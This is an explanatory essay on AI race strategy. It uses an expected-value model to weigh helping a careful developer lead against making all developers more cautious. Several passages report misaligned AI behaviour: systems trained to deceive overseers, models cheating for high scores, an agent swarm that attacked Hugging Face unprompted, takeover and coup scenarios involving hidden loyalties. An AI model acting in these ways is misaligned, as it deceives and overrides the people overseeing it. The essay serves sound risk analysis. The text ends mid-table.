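# Who builds transformative AI first, and how carefully: choosing actions when the two aims conflict

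## Two aims that can conflict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. People who want its arrival to go well can try to help a careful, well-intentioned company or country build it first, or they can try to make everyone who might build it more cautious and cooperative. An action that serves one of these aims often works against the other. For example, funding a careful company can make its rivals hurry, and when careful developers pause, others can overtake them.

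### Transformative AI, misaligned AI and races

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the definition from which most later ones start. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which AI meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

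- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

None of this requires a machine with feelings, or one that can do everything a person can.

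Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. The ambiguity matters to anyone choosing whom to support, because who is ahead can depend on which of the three descriptions is used. For example, the company with the most popular chatbot may not be the first to automate research.

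The developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI systems. They fear, or ought to fear, misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In a later essay, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky traced the danger to developers training these systems largely by trial and error. When the people giving the rewards are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and can unintentionally train a system to deceive them. He expected disaster if a system with unintended aims was powerful enough to defeat humanity. Checking for the problem gets harder as systems improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by the company that makes the Claude models, compares the overseer of a very capable system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

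Developers are in a race when each gains by being first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. To argue that the gain could be large, Karnofsky supposes that AI could do the equivalent of hundreds of years of science in a few months. A developer that had such AI a few months before anyone else would have technology that was in effect hundreds of years ahead. Even a much smaller lead would be worth hurrying for. Precautions take time and staff, because someone has to test the system, guard it against theft, and study its behaviour before building a bigger one. A developer that skips this work gets all the benefit of the time saved, but a disaster from misaligned AI would harm everyone, including careful rivals. So even a developer that would prefer to go slowly has a reason to hurry if it expects the others to.

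Commercial competition creates the same pressure. As Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prepared to sell shares to the public, DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) described both chief executives as hoping to use the money raised to outpace each other.

### Karnofsky's two views

*How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky 2021) describes the two aims as "frames". The competition frame gives most weight to who leads when transformative AI arrives, and the caution frame to avoiding rushed or adversarial development. Karnofsky later put each frame as a question in another post on his blog, Cold Takes: will the right or the wrong people build powerful AI first, and will we "screw things up and all lose"?

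The caution view rests on a ranking of the ways the transition could go. From worst to best, Karnofsky listed:

1. Misaligned AI. Systems with aims of their own expand through space in pursuit of them, and sideline humanity or drive it extinct.
2. "Adversarial Technological Maturity". Rival powers have AI that does what they want, and perhaps also digital people, meaning computer simulations of persons. Both can copy themselves without limit, so whoever expands fastest gains the most influence. The powers try furiously to outpace each other or go to war, and a single regime, or a single person, could end up in permanent control of a large part of the galaxy.
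3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and agree on limits, for instance on how many digital people each may create and in which region of space.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. He took this idea from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

He did not treat the order as absolute, because rivalry between powers could be worse than misaligned AI if it put people who deliberately inflict suffering in charge. He also admitted that hardly anyone had discussed how the period of reflection would work, or whether it could lead to a fair outcome.

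The competition view rests on the exception about cruel rulers. If one country develops transformative AI first, its government may decide whether and how to regulate an explosion of new technologies, and the people running the leading companies may have unusual influence over that decision. It could then matter enormously whether the government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use the technology to entrench one group. Karnofsky could not name a government he felt great about on this last point.

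The two views lead to different actions. Someone who holds the competition view might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up companies whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely. Someone who holds the caution view might work on trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of military conflict. They might also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and ask companies to think harder before they publish results or scale them up.

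More AI investment in a democracy improves the odds that a democracy leads, but it leaves less time for research on misalignment. It also gives other governments a reason to start their own projects, which Karnofsky's later essay raised as a worry about the campaign to interest American policymakers in AI. Discouraging investment leaves more time but makes a democracy less likely to lead. The investors and companies most likely to listen are also the conscientious ones, which leaves the field to the rest. Two people could agree on all these consequences and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they weigh them differently.

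### The conflict in practice

The early history of ChatGPT shows how the two aims can conflict. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, promising to prioritise safety. According to a Reuters story carried by Inside Retail in June 2026, rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to prepare a competing product as fast as they could, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. People who had funded Anthropic because of its caution had therefore helped pay for the project that prompted OpenAI to hurry.

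The rumour may have brought the release forward by three or four months, since OpenAI was already building something similar and its officials had considered a launch in March 2023. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters did not report which precautions, if any, OpenAI dropped in those two weeks. Releasing a chatbot also differs from training a more dangerous system. Still, the release upended the plans of the large technology companies, so a lot of racing followed from one rumour about a careful competitor.

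Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and according to Reuters, Anthropic took about three years to catch up. The delayed release was probably only part of the reason, since OpenAI also had early success with reasoning models.

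The roles also change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was deliberately slowing down because of the risks of developing and testing more capable models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted this with the position of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies.

### Why Karnofsky expected people to favour competition

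Karnofsky worried that people would overrate the competition view by default, and for bad reasons. He thought people get more excited about helping the good side beat the bad side than about avoiding an impersonal failure that hurts everyone, and that they are overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up a favourite company or country also tends to be more lucrative and exciting than asking people to slow down. And falling behind a frightening rival is easier to picture than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. In the later piece, he imagined trying to explain all this to a friend, who grasps that AI could be tremendously powerful and runs off to help the right people build it as fast as possible, before taking in the case for caution.

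These observations about human nature give a funder or an official reason to be suspicious when the exciting option also looks like the responsible one. The point about overconfidence seems the strongest. But Karnofsky offered no data for any of them, and they do not show that the competition view is wrong. In the follow-up essay, he described a pattern he had seen himself, in which company A claims to be helping the world by trying to build transformative AI before company B, and company B claims the same about company A.

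His suggested test was to put more trust in companies that show they are willing to hurt their own chances of leading to lower the risk for everyone. "Careful developer" ought to mean something close to this, a company that would accept more delay or loss than its rivals to reduce the risk of disaster. A company has to show that it meets this standard, and the test is awkward because a company that passes it loses some of the lead its supporters wanted it to have.

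### Views that one person can hold together

In 2021, Karnofsky gave both views serious weight and was unsure which mattered more. He has also backed developers while warning about haste. Open Philanthropy, which he co-led, granted OpenAI 30 million dollars, a decision he discusses in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Many other people are in a similar position, and treating the two views as rival camps would misdescribe most of them.

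Either view can also lead to actions that people usually associate with the other. Karnofsky's example was someone who holds the caution view but wants one country to move fast now, so that it gets far enough ahead to take its time later and concentrate on avoiding misaligned AI. Conversely, someone who mainly wants to keep the United States ahead of China might welcome an American slowdown if ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is right that the country would probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

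The plan to hurry first and be careful later needs a lead long enough to use for the careful work. Recent leads look short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of building one) by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

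Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back a model named Mythos from February to June. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, estimated that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic built a lead and then gave up part of it to be careful. The post gives little credit to the newer delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins.

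A more basic objection to the plan is that the hurrying happens first and rivals respond to it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) induces others to race as well. He granted that its example also pushes them towards better practices, but he considers those practices woefully inadequate and not enough to justify the extra speed. Someone with a higher opinion of the practices could accept his account of the incentives and still support the company.

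### The order of the estimates

Arguments like this one are hard to settle when people judge an action as a whole, so it helps to consider separately how the action changes who is likely to be first and how it changes the precautions that developers take. The next step is to estimate how much it matters who is first. Karnofsky thought this depended mainly on how hard misalignment is to prevent, since a good winner is little use if its AI escapes its control. After that, it helps to estimate how the other developers would respond if one of them received help, and whether a longer lead would make the leader more careful or less.

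Deciding whether to slow down requires estimating how much of a lead would be lost and, if the slowdown depends on promises from others, whether they will keep them. We need these estimates before we can compare backing a careful company with backing a country or an alliance, or compare either with the smaller set of actions that look good on both views, some of which are on Karnofsky's own list.

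## Writing down both effects of an action

Suppose that only two developers could build transformative AI first: a careful one, C, and its rival, R. A rough value for this situation needs five numbers:

- q is the chance that C is first, so R's chance is 1 − q.
- sC and sR are the chances that the winner's AI is safe, meaning that it causes no disaster, if the winner is C or R.
- vC and vR are the values of a safe outcome under C or R.

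Disaster counts as 0, whoever causes it. Weighting each safe outcome by its probability gives the expected value:

expected value = q × sC × vC + (1 − q) × sR × vR

The sum and the numbers below are an original illustration, not an estimate of any real company's prospects, but similar formulas have been published. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used one in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when two rival states would each gain from halting work on superintelligence. In their formula, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and losing control of the AI carries a separate penalty. If that penalty is 0 and W is 0.3, their formula becomes the sum above with vC at 1 and vR at 0.7. But they were calculating one state's payoff, and someone who wants the transition to go well for everyone should use values that reflect how each outcome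 affects everyone.

Because disaster counts as 0, vR and vC measure how much better each safe win is than disaster. If vC is 1 and vR is 0.7, a safe win by R gets the world 70% of the way from disaster to a safe win by C. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than "nothing" can keep the formula and raise vR. For example, they might score disaster at −1, a safe win by R at 0.7 and a safe win by C at 1. R's win is then 1.7 units above disaster and C's is 2, so with vC still set to 1, vR becomes 0.85. The worse disaster is by comparison, the closer vR gets to 1.

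### Help for the careful developer

An action can change the expected value by changing q (its winner effect) or by changing sC and sR (its race effect). Most actions have both effects. This is one reason Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, found it hard to say whether a good outcome becomes more likely when someone founds a new AI company or campaigns for more safeguards.

Suppose q = 0.4, sC = 0.8, sR = 0.6, vC = 1 and vR = 0.7. C is a little behind, but its AI is more likely to be safe and people would prefer the future it would bring. A win by C contributes 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.320 and a win by R contributes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, so the expected value is 0.572.

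Now a funder gives C enough help to raise q by 10 percentage points, to 0.5. If nothing else changes, the expected value rises to 0.400 + 0.210 = 0.610, so the winner effect is 0.038. A quicker way to get this figure is to compare the expected value of a win by C, 0.80, with that of a win by R, 0.42. Moving 10 points of probability from R to C gains a tenth of the difference, which is 0.038.

But R may respond to the help by hurrying, and C may then hurry too. To find how much hurry would cancel the gain, let both safety chances fall by the same amount, d:

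1. The expected value becomes 0.5 × (0.8 − d) + 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.6 − d).
2. Multiplied out, this is 0.610 − 0.85d.
3. It equals the original 0.572 when 0.85d = 0.038, so d is about 0.045.

The gain disappears if both developers' safety chances fall by about 4.5 points, to 75.5% for C and 55.5% for R. With these numbers, a point of safety for both developers is worth more than two points of C's chance of winning. If only R hurries and cuts its precautions, its safety chance has to fall by almost 11 points before the help does net harm.

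When an action has both effects, their sizes depend slightly on which one we calculate first. Suppose the help adds 10 points to q and lowers each developer's safety chance by 3 points. If we change q first, the winner effect is +0.0380 and the race effect is −0.0255. If we change the safety chances first, the figures are +0.0371 and −0.0246. The total is +0.0125 either way.

The order of large changes can matter a great deal. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when three companies race and 6% when a common rule sets the pace for all of them. The companies race because they compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. Removing the competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap between the two probabilities, but removing it second closes only 39%. Gan took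 the inputs from a scenario and did not measure them, but order matters for any numbers of this kind, so someone comparing two large actions should compare the totals.

### A slowdown by one developer or both

Return to the starting numbers, and suppose that C slows down alone and spends the time on testing, which adds 5 points to sC. The expected value rises to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.252 = 0.592, a gain of 0.020. This time the danger is that R becomes likelier to win. Let q fall by x:

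1. The expected value becomes (0.4 − x) × 0.85 + (0.6 + x) × 0.42.
2. Multiplied out, this is 0.592 − 0.43x.
3. It equals 0.572 when 0.43x = 0.020, so x is about 0.047.

C's slowdown does net harm if it lowers C's chance of being first by more than about 4.7 percentage points, from 40% to below about 35.3%.

If both developers slow down and each gains 5 points of safety, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.613. The gain is 0.041, about twice as large as when C acts alone. The break-even follows in the same way:

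1. A win by R is now worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, so the expected value becomes (0.4 − x) × 0.85 + (0.6 + x) × 0.455.
2. Multiplied out, this is 0.613 − 0.395x.
3. It equals 0.572 when 0.395x = 0.041, so x is about 0.104.

A joint slowdown is therefore worthwhile if it lowers q by less than about 10.4 points. Its initial gain is larger than if C slowed down alone, and each point of q that C loses does less harm because R's AI is safer than before. C should also lose fewer points because R slows down too, although that depends on R keeping its word.

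All these break-evens depend on the starting numbers, and in particular on how hard alignment is, which affects both safety chances.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum includes only two developers. Adding a term for a third is easy, but a new developer may also change how the others behave. In Gan's model, a company gains more from speed when it has more rivals to take the prize from, and the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Someone who founds a careful company to improve the field also adds a competitor, and the sum leaves out that effect unless the founder lowers sC and sR by hand.

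The sum also assumes that the race has one winner and then stops. Developers might tie, or the loser might go on to build its own system, which could be unsafe even if the winner's was not. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. A lead may also be short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on one index of AI capabilities had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. If the lead keeps changing like this until transformative AI arrives, helping C get in front today may have little effect on q. But if AI speeds up science as much as Karnofsky supposed, even a short lead at the right moment could be decisive.

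The sum counts only the winner's safety, but a disaster can happen before anyone wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that also assumes only the winner's safety matters. In Gan's model, by contrast, every company adds danger while developing its systems, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

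In one small example from 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. We can account for such disasters by multiplying the whole sum by the chance of reaching the finish. If helping C raised the chance of an early disaster from zero to 6.2%, that alone would cancel the 0.038 gain.

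The sum gives no value to time, so the only downside of a slowdown is a worse chance for C. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also harms people now alive, many of whom would die while waiting for the medicine that AI might bring. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His conclusion depends on counting only existing people. Someone who also counts future generations will usually accept more delay, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe. Under either view, the harm from waiting is easy to add to the sum. If it lowered the value of both safe outcomes by about 7%, it would cancel the gain from the joint slowdown.

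The sum's most serious omission is probably how rivals respond. It takes q and the safety chances as given, but developers choose their speed partly by watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game between two profit-seeking firms and finds that, at intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the same firms could end up in either state depending on what each expects of the other. An action that changes those expectations could have a race effect much larger than its direct effect on anyone's budget.

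### Counting only one effect

The most common error is to estimate one effect and assume, without saying so, that the other is zero. People who want to help a favourite developer tend to say that the others "would race anyway", and people who want it to slow down tend to say that nobody will overtake it. Either claim may be roughly true, but each is an estimate that needs evidence, and the break-even values show how accurate it has to be. In the example, helping C is worthwhile only if it lowers both developers' safety by less than about half a point for each point it adds to q, and a race effect described as "small" could easily be larger than that.

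In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that most developers would race anyway because too many of them do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. If everyone who shares his worries left the field, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He thought the remaining developers would be delighted and would quickly take the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had a large financial stake in it through his wife, who had co-founded it.

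He did not make this error, because he estimated the effect and explained why he thought it was small. He also expected some of it to be good. A leading company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals then adopt, which would raise sR in the sum. But his answer mainly concerns how fast AI would progress if the worried people left, while the sum depends on how many precautions the remaining developers would take. A rival that would race anyway can still skip more tests when it feels threatened.

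*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous move into account, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies with boards and regulators, but it is some evidence that the race effect is not zero.

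Gan's calculations suggest that rivals may respond to one company's restraint by either slowing down or speeding up. When one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they use for it from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That fall is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. When the act of restraint is small, the rivals slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what each company would keep without it, and speed up if the prize is small. They don't respond at all only on the boundary between these cases, which is exactly where Gan's main example happens to lie.

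The belief that nobody will overtake can be wrong in the same way. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races has an 85% chance of safe AI if it wins, and a state that pauses has a 100% chance. Suppose two states are equally capable, and each values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0.7 and disaster at 0. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.723. If one pauses alone and it is fairly clear what building superintelligence requires, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 18% and its payoff falls to 0.669. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, its chance of winning drops only to 32% and its payoff is 0.725, slightly better than racing. So the same pause can be harmful or mildly helpful depending on how much it lowers the chance of winning, and someone who assumed it wouldn't lower that chance would have approved of it in both cases.

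A long enough lead can make the assumption reasonable for a while. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, most of that help fades as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

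A slowdown can make the leader's AI safer and still raise the total risk. In the same paper, a national ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's AI but raises the probability for the world as a whole, because it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. An official who looked only at the leader's safety would count the ceiling as a success.

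## Judging how much it matters who is first

In the example above, a win by C was worth 0.80 and a win by R was worth 0.42. The difference of 0.38 measures how much it matters who is first. We can split it into a part that comes from safety and a part that comes from values:

sC × vC − sR × vR = (sC − sR) × vC + sR × (vC − vR)

The safety part is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, because C is more likely to avoid a disaster. The values part is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, because people would prefer C's future even if both developers' AI were safe. To estimate these parts for real developers, we have to judge each developer on four things:

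- Skill at making AI safe. Can its researchers find dangerous tendencies in a system and remove them? If they publish their methods, rivals can use them too, so a large difference in skill may lead to only a small difference between sC and sR.
- Willingness to pay for safety. A skilled team is little use if managers release the system before the team has finished. The best evidence is a sacrifice of the kind that Karnofsky's test looks for.
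- What it would do with the power. It might share the benefits and put off irreversible decisions, or it might entrench itself.
- Who could hold it to account. A board, a court, a legislature or the developer's own staff might be able to stop it from abusing its power, provided they can still do so after it has won.

Skill and willingness determine sC and sR, while intentions and accountability determine vC and vR. The company with the best safety researchers might also have a founder whom nobody can remove, and someone who admires the researchers could easily credit the founder for their work.

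### How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

The size of each part depends mostly on how hard it is to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the aims its developers intend. In the table, vC stays at 1 and vR at 0.7, and only the safety chances change. As before, the help raises C's chance of being first from 40% to 50%.

| | Alignment very hard | Earlier example | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|---|
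| sC and sR | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.99 and 0.97 |
| Value of a win by C | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| Value of a win by R | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.679 |
| Difference | 0.065 | 0.380 | 0.311 |
| Part from safety | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Part from values | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| Fall in both safety chances that cancels the help | 0.8 points | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |

When alignment is very hard, the help gains a tenth of the difference between C winning and R winning, or 0.0065. Dividing this by 0.85, as before, gives a break-even of about 0.8 percentage points. The help does net harm if the race it provokes lowers both developers' safety chances by more than that. C's AI is twice as likely to be safe as R's, but disaster is by far the most likely result whoever wins. Adding one point to both developers' safety chances would do more good than adding ten points to C's chance of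 being first.

When alignment is easy, the break-even is 0.0311 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.7 points. This is less than the 4.5 points in the earlier example, but racing probably won't cause a fall that large. It would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 4.7% under C and from 3% to 6.7% under R, and skipping some tests probably won't do that much damage when even the less careful developer is 97% likely to succeed. About 94% of the difference between the winners comes from values in this case, compared with 23% when alignment is very hard.

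This makes the easy case very sensitive to vR. The fall in C's safety chance that would cancel the benefit of helping C is only 0.7 of a point if R's future would be almost as good as C's (vR = 0.95), but almost 20 points if a safe win by R would be as bad as a disaster (vR = 0). When alignment is very hard, the same two values give break-evens of only about 0.5 and 2 points. Someone who thinks R would be a tyrant therefore has a strong reason to help C if alignment is easy, but a much weaker one if both developers will probably lose control of their AI.

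Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is can average the gains across the columns. If each column is equally likely, the help is worth 0.025 on average, and a fall of about 3 points in both safety chances cancels it. This assumes that a race lowers safety equally in every column, but it would probably lower it most in the middle one, where precautions often determine whether a system is safe.

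### What researchers think about the difficulty

Researchers disagree about which column is closest to the truth. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the risk from misalignment below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest gave answers across almost the whole range in between. More recent statements cover nearly as wide a range.

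Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, is at the pessimistic end. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he predicted that superintelligent AI built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. He also cited a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, and said the median answer was roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if we keep building it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.

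Paul Christiano is closer to the middle but still very worried. He co-invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes we will do better, but expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

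Part of Paul Christiano's evidence is that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In a November interview, Christiano said he expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while speeding up AI research, which means relying on systems whose alignment is still in doubt.

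Good behaviour in current models does not settle how much it matters who is first. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned. He said it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of his favourite, Claude 3 Opus, or those of a median human, but he remains very worried about future systems.

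Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains where he parts company with the strongest pessimists. Their argument, as he describes it, has three steps:

1. Developers train a system to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with almost all of them, so the system learns to seek power in general.
3. When the system is capable enough, it seeks power in the real world at humanity's expense.

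Amodei objects that this assumes a system with a single, coherent goal. He says Anthropic's research has found that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and that later training selects among these more than it creates a new goal. He still thinks misalignment is a real risk, because some of the strange behaviour that training produces could be persistent and destructive, and might not appear during testing. He says the odds of overcoming AI's risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. The company he runs would have to stop its main work if the strongest pessimists were right, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

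The incidents of 2026 count against the most confident optimists' view that AI will do nothing dangerous unless someone asks. Christiano believes that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. The attack is evidence that capable agents can work together to do serious things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers can fix the problem before systems become powerful enough to take over.

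These estimates measure different things, so we can't use them directly in the sum. Christiano's coin flip is for an all-out race, and it would put both safety chances at around 0.5 if takeover were the only kind of disaster. The survey median is for extinction, which is narrower than losing control. Still, both are much closer to the middle column than to the first. Scher's prediction belongs in the first column and LeCun's view in the last. On this evidence, someone choosing an action should give the middle column substantial weight and check whether the same action is still best in the other two.

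### Why the winner could matter greatly

If developers can make AI do what they want, the main danger comes from their own goals. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that can take ten actions for every one anyone else takes. He distinguishes the risk that a dictator or rogue company uses this country to dominate the world from the risk that the country has hostile aims of its own.

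Such a regime could last much longer than past dictatorships, which had to survive the deaths of their rulers and the disloyalty of their officials. Karnofsky's extreme example on Cold Takes is a society of digital people, who need not age or die. Whoever set up their virtual environment could program it to reset everyone to an earlier state whenever the wrong person gained power or the wrong religion became popular. Digital people may never exist, but a regime could last a very long time without them if loyal AI systems could do the work of its police, soldiers and administrators.

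The same substitution could help a small group take power in the first place. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the capital and officials to keep the government running. These people can refuse, which is an important protection even in countries with weak laws. Researchers who developed the argument about AI-enabled coups in 2025 described three ways in which AI could remove that protection:

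- A head of state or company could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone inside a developer could secretly train a loyalty into a system. If tests failed to find it, a government might deploy the system throughout its army, and the system might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons.

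The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, because an elected leader or the executives of a private company could also attempt a coup, so accountability is especially important. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, record how senior staff use the best models, and give several institutions access to those models. These measures work best if they are in place before anyone has a decisive advantage.

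All three routes need AI that obeys the plotters, so a successful coup is mostly a danger when alignment is fairly easy. A coup attempt could also end with a misaligned AI keeping the power for itself, because plotters who replace people with AI have to trust it with the power they are seizing and have few loyal humans left to watch it.

Some people accept that concentrated power is a grave danger but don't conclude that we should back one developer. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for many competing developers and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks broad access would help defenders protect their systems and let people use each other's AI to check for problems. LeCun regards centralised control as the biggest danger. If they are right, it is a mistake to help any one developer pull far ahead, even one with good intentions.

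Karnofsky raises the opposite worry, that powerful AI might spread too widely before anyone has assessed the risks. He cites a scenario from Bostrom in which better tools let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. Wide access to AI also means that fewer people would have to cooperate to carry out a damaging attack. So Naam's plan seems most attractive if defenders gain more from broad access than attackers do, and whether they do may differ between computer security and biology.

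### Why the winner could matter less

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a state with superintelligence might become more powerful than all others, but that an AI that escaped human control could become the dominant power instead. The country whose company built the system would then have no special say over the future. This argument is strong in the first column of the table and weak in the last, so it supports caution only to the extent that alignment is hard.

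Even if alignment is easy, power can corrupt people who meant well. The people who control the winning AI may also be different from those who attracted supporters years earlier, because founders leave, investors gain influence, and a government might take over a successful project. An estimate of vC should therefore cover everyone who could plausibly be in charge when the technology works.

Suppose that if C wins, there is a one-in-five chance that it abuses its power so badly that the result is as bad as a disaster. Then vC falls from 1 to 0.8. If alignment is easy, the difference between the winners falls from 0.311 to 0.113, so the 10-point help is worth about a third as much as before.

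Accountability also makes it matter less who wins. Suppose new laws keep any winner from abusing its power, which raises vR from 0.7 to 0.9 and leaves vC at 1. If alignment is easy and C has a 40% chance of winning, the laws add 0.6 × 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.116 to the expected value, almost four times the gain from helping C. If alignment is very hard, they add only 0.006, about the same as helping C. Someone who mainly fears a bad winner should compare supporting a favourite with making every possible winner accountable.

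Current US arrangements are a modest start. According to TVW, President Trump chose a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine their most capable models before release, rather than requiring the industry to do so. A check before release would do little to stop a group from misusing a model inside the company that built it.

### Independent comparisons of developers

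The broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and then averaged the areas to get an overall score.

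| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
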